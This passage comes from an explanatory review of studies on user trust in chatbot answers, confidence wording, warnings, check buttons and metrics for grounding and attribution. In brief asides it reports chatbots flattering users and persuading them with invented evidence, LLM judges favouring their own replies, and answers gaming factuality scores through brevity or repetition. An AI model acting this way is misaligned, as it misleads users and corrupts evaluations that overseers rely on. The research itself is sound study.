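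Many people make the opposite mistake, underreliance, which means rejecting a system's output when it is right. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants were much less likely to accept the chatbot's answer when they thought a question was too hard for it. They avoided some wrong answers this way but also rejected some right ones, and overall they did slightly worse. When the researchers asked how they had decided what to believe, 31 people wrote that they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 that they trusted them by default, while most mentioned neither.

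People with more prior trust in chatbots likewise did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, so trust made no clear difference to their overall scores. (The researchers asked about trust after the quiz, so the chatbot's mistakes could have affected what people reported.) A general warning to trust chatbots less would therefore help some users and harm others. Knowing more about chatbots was more useful, since people who knew more scored better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right.

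Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who answered medical questions with an AI's help checked the facts less often and did worse than people who answered without it.

### Fluency apart from length, warmth and argument

Studies often credit fluency with raising trust when something else could have raised it. In 2024, for example, Purdue University researchers examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found misleading information in 52% of them. According to Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024), people were still more likely to trust the answers because they were polite and well-spoken. But the answers were also much wordier than those of human programmers, which could have made them look thorough.

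The effect of length on its own is largely untested. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with more messages were no more persuasive, but they didn't vary how long each message was. They also found that people were more likely to give in when the adviser's opening message flattered them. This held after they controlled for how the person had begun the conversation, but they didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

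There is stronger evidence that argument persuades people. Conversations changed more than twice as many answers as one-line hints did, and restricting GPT-4o to accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half. Chatbots seem to persuade people mainly by giving reasons, or what look like reasons. Most users can't check those reasons during the conversation, so invented evidence can work as well as real evidence.

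Poor fluency may reduce trust more than extra fluency increases it. In the translation study described earlier, a clumsy passage damaged trust far more than a fluent but misleading one. ChatGPT's texts gained no extra credibility from being clearer than Wikipedia's. If both results hold more generally, bad prose makes people suspicious, but improving prose that is already good enough adds little trust. Current assistants rarely write badly enough to make users suspicious.

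## Whether confidence statements, warnings and checking tools help

Current assistants write wrong answers as smoothly as right ones, so users need some other sign of which answers to doubt. Developers can make an assistant's wording more or less confident, put a label or warning beside its answers, or give users a way to check them.

Confidence statements, warnings and checking tools can all lower trust, but this helps most when users lose trust mainly in the wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and a user accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong (these figures are invented). The user then accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A warning that lowers acceptance to 70% for all answers reduces these to 56 and 14, so the user avoids 4 errors but rejects 16 more right answers. A signal that lowered acceptance to 70% for only the wrong answers would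 prevent the same 4 errors without making the user reject any more right answers. Looking up a right answer after rejecting it may take only a minute, so even a warning about every answer could be worthwhile for drug doses.

### Linguistic calibration

People often express doubt in words, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it's Lima". A chatbot is linguistically calibrated if the confidence or doubt in its wording matches how likely it is to be right. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) tested this with BlenderBot in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. BlenderBot can reply that a kilogram of feathers is heavier than a kilogram of stone because feathers "are heavier than a kilogram of any other material".

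BlenderBot was given thousands of trivia questions to answer without any documents. It answered 29% of them confidently, but only 14% of those confident answers were right. Its accuracy over all the questions was 4.8%, which implies that about 1% of its other answers were right. Users could therefore treat confident wording as a sign that an answer was more likely to be right, but not as a reason to believe it, because most confident answers were wrong.

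BlenderBot's internal representations predicted its errors much better than its wording did. Mielke and colleagues therefore trained a second program, a calibrator, to estimate from those representations how likely an answer was to be right. They also trained BlenderBot to reword an answer with a chosen level of confidence, so that a doubtful "Los Angeles" could become "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles". This made the chatbot's stated confidence match its accuracy much more closely. The rewording can help readers see which answers to doubt, though it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

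### Overreliance risk

Confident wording does harm only when the answer is wrong and someone relies on it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured both error and reliance in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They asked GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, and told the models to include a phrase such as "I think" or "It's definitely" in each answer. Crowdworkers rated how much certainty GPT-4o's phrases expressed, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated Llama's.

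For the other half of the measurement, bilingual speakers saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of a reply. They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. When the opening words were strongly confident, they relied on the reply 65.42% of the time, averaged over four languages. Rathi and colleagues then multiplied the two rates:

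overreliance risk = rate of overconfident answers × rate of reliance on confident wording

For GPT-4o in English, the rate of overconfident answers, meaning the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong, was 11.26%. People relied on strong English wording 66.34% of the time, so the risk that a strongly worded answer is wrong and someone relies on it is 0.1126 × 0.6634, or 7.47%. Out of 1,000 strongly worded answers, about 113 would be wrong, and people would rely on about 75 of those.

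| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o, strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| GPT-4o, overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strongly worded answers that were wrong | 37.98% | 62.68% | 76.79% | 69.64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overreliance risk | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

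The risk averaged nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of the two Llama models. Both models date from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but the reliance rates may well still apply.

The Japanese results show why adding more hedges may not help. The same bilingual speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, even though most of GPT-4o's phrases in Japanese were weak ones like "I think". Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so to them a hedge is probably a weaker sign that the speaker is unsure.

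The formula assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. The experiment couldn't test this, because participants never saw the answers and so couldn't notice when one looked wrong. The error rates come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from geography trivia. The risk also applies only to strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's English answers. As a share of all its English answers, the figure would be about 3%.

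Models seldom state how confident they are unless told to. This doesn't protect readers, because, as Rathi and colleagues point out, people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Hedges make English readers more cautious, but whether they are more cautious about the wrong answers depends on the model. GPT-4o got about 19% of all the English questions wrong, but 11% of those it answered in strong terms. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 41% and 38%, so readers who trusted its hedged answers less would have doubted right and wrong answers almost equally.

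### What models know and what readers can tell

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to possible answers, with readers' confidence in its answers. Readers saw only the question, the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the paper's illustration, the model gives its answer a probability of 46%, while the reader is 95% sure of it.

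The researchers looked at two gaps. The calibration gap compares how far people's confidence is from the model's true accuracy with how far the model's own confidence is from it. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The internal confidence of the three models scored between 75% and 78%, but readers' confidence scored only 59% or 60%. Very little of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt therefore reached readers.

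A second experiment varied the explanations' confidence (low, medium or high) and length (long, short or a single phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]"). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that extra explanation raises trust in both. This is more direct evidence about length than Jones and colleagues' conversations, because Steyvers and colleagues controlled the length.

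Expressions of doubt such as "I am not sure" also lowered people's confidence in the answers. But every question appeared with every level of confidence, so much of the doubt was attached to right answers. To simulate a better system, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, so doubt lowers trust mainly in wrong answers when it matches the model's internal confidence.

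However, the matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across those experiments, they followed the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. Outside an experiment, people can look up an answer they doubt, which may be the main benefit of accurate statements of uncertainty.

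The researchers also chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People would look less overconfident on everyday questions that models usually answer correctly. Nobody in the study used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently reliable. People who used one might learn to pay more attention to its hedges.

### Confidence labels and source icons

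A developer can also put an indicator next to the answer without changing its wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several kinds of indicator on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

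Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording that suggested high or low confidence. The confidence level was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was correct, and rated it again.

Before learning which answers were correct, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so an arbitrary label influenced people's judgement about as much as the truth did. Warren and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect differed between correct and incorrect answers, so a low-confidence label lowers trust in both.

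The kind of indicator made little difference. Simple labels and source icons earned slightly more trust than percentages, but often none of the indicators did better than showing no indicator. The icons were part of a static picture, so people could not open the sources, and any effect came from seeing that there were some. People similarly prefer answers with more citations, whatever the cited pages contain. Sources that people can open may have a larger effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

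Once people learned whether the answer was correct, its correctness had a very large effect on their trust, and the kind of indicator no longer had a significant one. Feedback on accuracy had a similarly strong effect in Jones and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that a good indicator can't protect a chatbot's reputation from its mistakes. Indicators may still be useful, because they are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right.

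Trust fell further, on average, among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors more harshly, and therefore recommend cautious indicators. A simpler explanation is that high-confidence indicators had already raised trust, so it had further to fall.

The researchers also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some thought that 85% was the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. These readings call for different responses, since a user who is told only that an answer is faithful to its source still has to judge whether the source is reliable.

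People said they most wanted to know about low confidence when the subject was health, yet they were more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others whatever the indicator. All these results come from participants rating a single screenshot with no decision to make, so indicators might matter more or less to someone deciding whether to take a pill.

### A warning icon and a check button

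Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar's Penn State experiment, in which more conversational chatbots earned more trust, also tested whether people would check what they were told. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant, which then gave each of them false information. One of its claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy for treating cancer.

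McVerry describes four versions of the assistant. One had a small icon warning that information might be incorrect. Another had a button that people had to click to check the answer before they could go on. A third had the same kind of button but made clicking it optional, and a fourth had neither an icon nor a button. The icon alone had little effect on trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked it.

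As with the people who checked citations in Ding and colleagues' study, those who clicked may have already doubted the chatbot. Suppose 100 people have the optional button. Half of them doubt the chatbot and rate it 3 out of 7, and the other half rate it 5. If only the doubters click and the button has no effect, the average rating will be 3 among those who clicked and 5 among the rest. The average for all 100 will still be 4, the same as without a button.

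A fair test would therefore compare everyone who had a button with everyone who didn't, since people were assigned a version at random. The compulsory button is particularly useful because the people who had it couldn't choose whether to click. McVerry reports the fall in trust for people who clicked, without separating those who had to from those who chose to, so self-selection could explain some of the fall. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because someone who looks for evidence that ginger beats chemotherapy and finds none has a good reason to trust the claim less.

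The experiment used only false answers, so it didn't measure how checking affects trust in true ones. In principle, checking a true answer should maintain or raise trust, because the user would find the evidence. That would make checking more selective than a warning beside every answer. But an optional button can't help the half or more of users who never click it.

### General disclaimers

Many chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is easy to add and always true, but it does not show which answers are wrong. It might therefore lower trust in all answers equally, if people notice it at all.

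Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found a more selective effect. For each of 54 questions, they had GPT-3.5 write a genuine answer, a version with subtle fabrications and a version with blatant ones. In one set, the genuine answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version gave it as a "pale violet hue", and the blatant one described a brilliant neon green that space agencies were supposedly keeping secret. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

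| Answer | Average rating without the warning | Average rating with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not true ones, perhaps because it prompted people to read more carefully and notice errors. The effect was small. With the warning, people identified only 32% of the subtle fabrications as inaccurate, up from 25%. They also clicked "dislike" more often on false answers, but they were no less likely to "like" or share them.

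Other trials have been less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

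Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen while people did one of two tasks. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, without significantly slowing people down. It did not improve appropriate reliance when people estimated numbers from pictures.

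The task may explain some of these differences. Nahar and colleagues' participants were already looking for errors because they had been asked to rate accuracy, and someone working through an LSAT question can check the advice against the question's logic. A medical student with a difficult case may have no quick way to tell which part of the advice is wrong, in which case a warning to be careful doesn't help.

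More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which learning where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three areas. Users of a chatbot might be warned that it often gets the dates of obscure albums wrong, so that they doubt those answers but not the rest. But somebody would first have to discover the pattern, and it could change with the next version of the model.

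### Steps that make users pause

Designers can also add cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make users think before they can go on, such as having to say why the AI might be wrong. Research on these steps began before chatbots were common. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did. The steps that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating.

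Ghosh and colleagues tried the idea on the plans that AI systems now often write before carrying out a long task. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the five contained a planted error, such as steps in the wrong order. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

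People who examined the assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and those who considered changes to the plan overlooked the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound work. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either kind of question is better than none.

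Another reason for caution is that the raw and adjusted results conflict. In the raw figures, the people who examined assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent.

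Bo and colleagues also tested two measures meant to make people think before accepting advice. One highlighted the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest, and the other removed the direct answer so that people had to work it out from the rest of the advice. Both reduced overreliance and took people more time, but neither improved appropriate reliance. Warren and colleagues note that the highlighting also made people more likely to reject correct answers. So both measures made people more resistant to advice in general, but no better at recognising bad advice.

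Users' impressions are a poor guide to which measures work. In the LSAT and estimation tasks, people's confidence generally rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly. In the writing tasks, people found questions about changes to the plan more helpful than questions about assumptions, although the group that answered the questions about changes missed the most errors. Developers who keep the features users rate highest could easily discard the ones that protect users best.

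## How to measure whether an answer is supported

Users seldom know whether a source supports a chatbot's answer, so researchers need ways to measure this. Rashkin and colleagues developed their "according to" test into a full procedure called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), and several later measures use parts of it.

### Attributable to Identified Sources

In AIS, the system provides a statement s and one or more parts P of a collection, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. The statement passes if it meets three further conditions.

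1. People can understand s, given the earlier conversation and the time at which it appears.
2. Its meaning can be written as a declarative sentence that makes sense on its own.
3. A "generic hearer", meaning an ordinary listener with no special knowledge of the speakers, would affirm "According to P" followed by that sentence.

Rashkin and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about George Harrison. The user asks about Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". According to the passage P, Harrison lived from 25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001, and his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, was released in November 1968.

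A checker can't tell whether the source passage supports "he was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" still leaves out when. The checker has to use the conversation to expand the reply into something like "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out". Linguists call this expanded sentence an explicature.

The passage doesn't mention Harrison's age, so the checker also has to calculate it. Harrison turned 25 in February 1968 and was still 25 in November, so the statement passes. If the album had come out in January 1968, subtracting his birth year from the release year would still have given 25, but he would have been 24.

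AIS doesn't specify how much inference is too much. In another of the paper's examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know which films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. Annotators with different background knowledge could reasonably disagree about whether the source supports the statement.

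### Two questions for the annotators

Annotators first saw the reply and the earlier conversation without the source, and said whether they could understand the whole reply. If they could, they saw the source and said whether it fully supported the reply. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at first was crucial, because people otherwise tend to use it to fill gaps in an unclear reply. A reply failed if any part of it lacked support. For example, if the source says only that the New York subway opened in 1904, a reply that says it opened in "late 1904" fails.

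Five annotators judged each news summary, sentence describing a table, and chatbot reply, with the replies taken from two collections of conversations. Any two annotators gave the same verdict on support 88% to 92% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was between 0.69 and 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Two of the researchers also judged 50 chatbot replies and 50 summaries. The annotators agreed with them somewhat less often (78% for replies and 86% for summaries), mostly because the researchers were stricter about ambiguity. For example, the annotators accepted a reply about a charity founded by John Mayer, but the researchers rejected it because the document called him only "Mayer".

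A simple check suggests that the procedure measures what it should. Only 22% to 25% of models' understandable answers passed when the models had not seen the source document, compared with 87% to 88% when they had.

### What AIS leaves out

Annotators are instructed to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy. Reply B in the first section, which repeated its passage's wrong date for *Wonderwall Music*, would therefore pass. This rule lets an annotator judge support by reading one passage, without consulting the other sources that might be needed to check whether the answer is true. It also helps trace a false answer to its cause, which is probably the source if the answer passes and the system if it fails.

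Annotators also ignore relevance. A user asked in what era the British Invasion in music took place, and the system replied with a list of its leading bands. The source supported the list, so the reply passed even though it did not answer the question. Rashkin and colleagues intended AIS for use alongside other measures, and said that checking an answer against a known source is necessary but not sufficient.

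### Entailment models and generated questions

Even practised annotators took over a minute to check each chatbot reply and more than four minutes to check each summary, so researchers automate the process. One method uses an entailment model, a fairly small language model that predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The evaluator gives it the source as the first text and the reply as the second.

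This works less well when a reply mixes facts with chat, or when only one word is wrong. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) therefore checks a reply one phrase at a time by generating questions. In one of its examples, a chatbot said that coffee is "very acidic", while its source called it slightly acidic. Q² checks this reply as follows.

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, including "coffee".
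2. A model writes a question to which that phrase is the answer, here "What is very acidic?"
3. A second model answers the question from the reply. If it doesn't get "coffee", the program discards the question as faulty.
4. The second model then tries to answer the question from the source. It finds nothing there that is very acidic, so the question scores 0.
5. When both texts give an answer but in different words, such as "LA" and "Los Angeles", an entailment model decides whether they match.
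6. The program averages the scores for all the questions.

Q² correctly classified 77.3% of replies as consistent or inconsistent on a set that the researchers had chosen to be difficult, compared with 65.3% for an entailment model alone. Q² also produces a list of questions and answers that a developer can use to find the phrase that caused a low score.

Q² has trouble with ordinary conversation. One chatbot replied that purple was its favourite colour and lay between red and blue, and the source supported the second part. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", found the answer "my favorite color" in the reply and a different answer in the source, and lowered the score. For about 20% of randomly chosen replies, it produced no usable question, often because they were just chat, and it used the entailment model instead.

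Small entailment models are still competitive for some purposes. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used one to link each claim in an answer to its evidence. On text that stayed close to its source, the model found 92.7% of the errors, about the same as a large language model (91.5%), and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase heavily, it did barely better than chance.

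### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and a single verdict treats one small slip like a complete fabrication. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, instead split the answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and check each one against a chosen source:

FActScore of a reply = atomic facts that the source supports / all atomic facts in the reply

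A system's score is the average over the questions it answers. Min and colleagues tested this on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, a figure now mainly of historical interest. *OpenFActScore*, an open-source version from 2025, keeps the same two steps, splitting text into atomic facts and checking each one.

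Suppose a chatbot writes: "George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. He was 25 when his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968, and he had recorded all of it in Bombay. It was a hit in Britain." The sources include the passage from the AIS example, which also calls Harrison the lead guitarist of the Beatles, and one invented for this illustration, which says he recorded part of the album in Bombay. A program splits the reply into claims and replaces each pronoun with a name. It then retrieves the most relevant passage for each claim, and a language model gives a verdict on whether the passage supports the claim.

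| Claim | Passage retrieved | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles | Biography | Yes |
| *Wonderwall Music* was Harrison's first solo album | Biography | Yes |
| *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968 | Biography | Yes |
| Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out | Biography | Yes, by arithmetic |
| Harrison recorded all of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay | Recording history | No, only part of it |
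| *Wonderwall Music* was a hit in Britain | Neither is relevant | No |

Four of the six claims have support, so the score is 67%. But the reply has no fixed number of claims. Another program might split the first claim into three (Harrison was a guitarist, he was in the Beatles, and he was their lead guitarist) and add the claim that *Wonderwall Music* is an album.

| Unit of counting | Supported | Score |
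|---|---|---|
| The whole reply | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Sentences | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| The six claims above | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Nine smaller claims | 7 of 9 | 78% |

The words are the same in every row. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns about this effect, and that a splitting program can also leave out claims or add new ones, so scores are comparable only if the same program did the splitting.

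Splitting a claim into smaller ones can also lose part of its meaning. If a reply says that an album sold badly because it had few vocals, a source may support both the poor sales and the few vocals but not the causal link between them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore requires the smaller claims to preserve causes, conditions, comparisons and the order of events.

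### High scores for saying little

As with citation recall and precision, the chatbot could have scored 100% by stopping after its first sentence, a weakness that Min and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure also gives every fact equal weight, so getting a drug's dose wrong lowers the score as much as getting its manufacturer wrong.

An answer can score well by repeating itself. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that just said "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and distinct. Repetition then no longer helps, but a short answer with one informative claim can still score 100%.

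Another remedy is to check separately whether the reply does what the user asked. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark of 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long answer. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons for a fall in revenue, and the model replies only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The benchmark disqualifies this reply because it gives no reason, even though the document supports it. Disqualifying such replies lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

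FACTS Grounding passes a reply only if every claim that needs support has it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results from its December 2025 edition alongside those of other tests, including one in which models answer factual questions from memory. A model can evidently learn more facts without getting better at sticking to a document. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the memory questions correctly, compared with 63.2% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored lower on grounding (69.0% against 74.2%).

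### How often automatic judges agree with people

FACTS uses large language models as judges to grade other models' replies. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 replies and chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rates they report imply the following counts.

| Judge | Unsupported replies caught | Supported replies wrongly rejected | Overall agreement with people |
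|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |

Overall agreement with people is a poor way to choose a judge. People found full support in 252 of the 320 replies, so a program that approved every reply would have agreed with them 79% of the time while missing all 68 that lacked full support. When GPT-5 rejected a reply, people disagreed in 69 of 115 cases, or 60%. The margins of error on the models' grounding scores don't include the judges' mistakes, so the scores are less certain than those narrow margins imply.

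The judge's instructions can greatly affect its verdicts. In Jacovi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o approved 94% of unsupported replies when it had to give one verdict on the whole reply. When it had to label each sentence and quote the evidence, it approved only 32% of unsupported replies, but it also wrongly rejected 17% of supported ones, up from 1%. Models also scored their own replies about 3% higher on average than those of other models, so FACTS uses more than one judge.

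Judges tend to do better on single claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of 101 claims. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that this annotator found unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient. Compared with a second annotator, it missed 14 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 6 supported ones. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a committee of judges matched the majority human verdict on 92 of 100 question-document pairs.

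Researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a judge each approve 90% of claims. If they did so at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. This may partly explain the results in *EJAI* (2026), which tested a system that answers questions about data centres and environmental justice. GPT-4o's raw agreement with people on faithfulness was comparable to people's agreement with one another, but its kappa with people was 0.20, compared with 0.34 between people.

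Average scores can hide disagreements between human and automatic judges about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had people and GPT-5.4 score the groundedness of a university policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Their averages were almost the same (1.63 and 1.67), but kappa for individual answers was only 0.40. When a judge is too strict with some answers and too lenient with others, the errors partly cancel in the average. An automatic judge can therefore be good enough for comparing two chatbots but not for deciding whether a user can safely rely on a particular answer.

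### When people are wrong

Agreement with people is an imperfect standard because people make mistakes too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 systems. Both labelled each sentence as having full, partial or no support from its first cited passage. They chose the same label 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient and found no support for 18% of sentences, compared with 35% for the human assessors.

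Thakur and colleagues then gave 537 of the disagreements to another person, who hadn't seen either label. This person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of the cases that the first assessors had labelled from scratch, and with the first assessor in 31%. The human assessors had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and had sometimes approved sentences that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they relied on memory. GPT-4o tended to miss errors at the end of a sentence, and gave partial credit when a passage was only on the same theme.

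On another set of topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. That could mean the labels helped them find evidence, or that they relied too much on GPT-4o. The same doubt applies to *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026). People confirmed 234 of 245 automatic verdicts on grounding, but the audit compared each item directly with the automatic verdict. A better test would have people judge support before seeing the automatic verdict.

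Some claims may not have one right label. In a test for *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students agreed on the labels for only 73% of 200 claims, while labels from a small model, GPT-5 nano, matched each student's about 77% of the time. The claims came from the dataset for FActScore, which rests on the assumption that whether a claim is supported is beyond dispute. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also reports 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous examples in datasets used to test automatic checkers.

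Newer judges may add a different problem by rejecting claims that people accept. In *EJAI*'s human-checked sample, GPT-6 Astra rejected 18 claims that GPT-4o accepted, and both human raters accepted 15 of them. Eleven of those 15 involved the same question about a claim's scope, repeated across different versions of the system. Astra may be too strict, or it may be catching something that people let pass, and we can't tell which from agreement figures.

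### Where automatic judges fail

A judge can't find a conflict with a source it hasn't seen. Kumar and colleagues report that three language models scored 56.5% to 58.7% on a collection of claim-checking tests without the source, where 50% is chance, and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Retrieving only the passages nearest to the claims usually works, since about 11% of the source was enough to find 98% of the errors that a judge found with all of it.

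Some answers are supported only by several passages together. If three pages each give one film's running time, no single page supports the total for the trilogy. A judge that checks one page at a time could mark each as partial support and never approve a correct total. Thakur and colleagues checked one passage at a time because GPT-4o seemed to judge better with one than with several, though they tested this only informally. FACTS Grounding doesn't show how well judges handle such cases, because it excludes requests that require mathematics or complex reasoning.

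**Claims that something is absent.** Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that it couldn't tell from its passages, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge caught the error when it had the passages but missed it in all three attempts without them, presumably because the reply sounded suitably cautious. To confirm that such a reply is right, a judge would need to read everything the system had, since the figure could be on any page. A program that looks only for positive facts to check may not extract such a claim.

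A judge can mark a claim such as "He was 25" as unsupported simply because the claim doesn't identify "he". *DnDScore* (2024) tested adding context to claims after splitting, and the verdict changed for 19% of them, mostly from unsupported to supported. Nearly half of the changes to "supported" involved replacing a pronoun. Context can also be missing from the source. Three of five AIS annotators rejected a reply about awards won by Ann Veneman because the document referred to her only as "she" and "Veneman".

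**Claims about the conversation.** If a chatbot says "You told me you're allergic to nuts", the evidence is in the transcript, so a judge with only web pages can't check it. In AIS, annotators use the conversation to understand a reply but look for support in the source text, P. When one system answered a question about the Verve's other albums by repeating its own earlier remark about *A Northern Soul*, all five annotators rejected the reply because the document didn't support it. An evaluator testing claims about the conversation should include the transcript in P and label each speaker, so that the chatbot's earlier guesses don't count as the user's statements.

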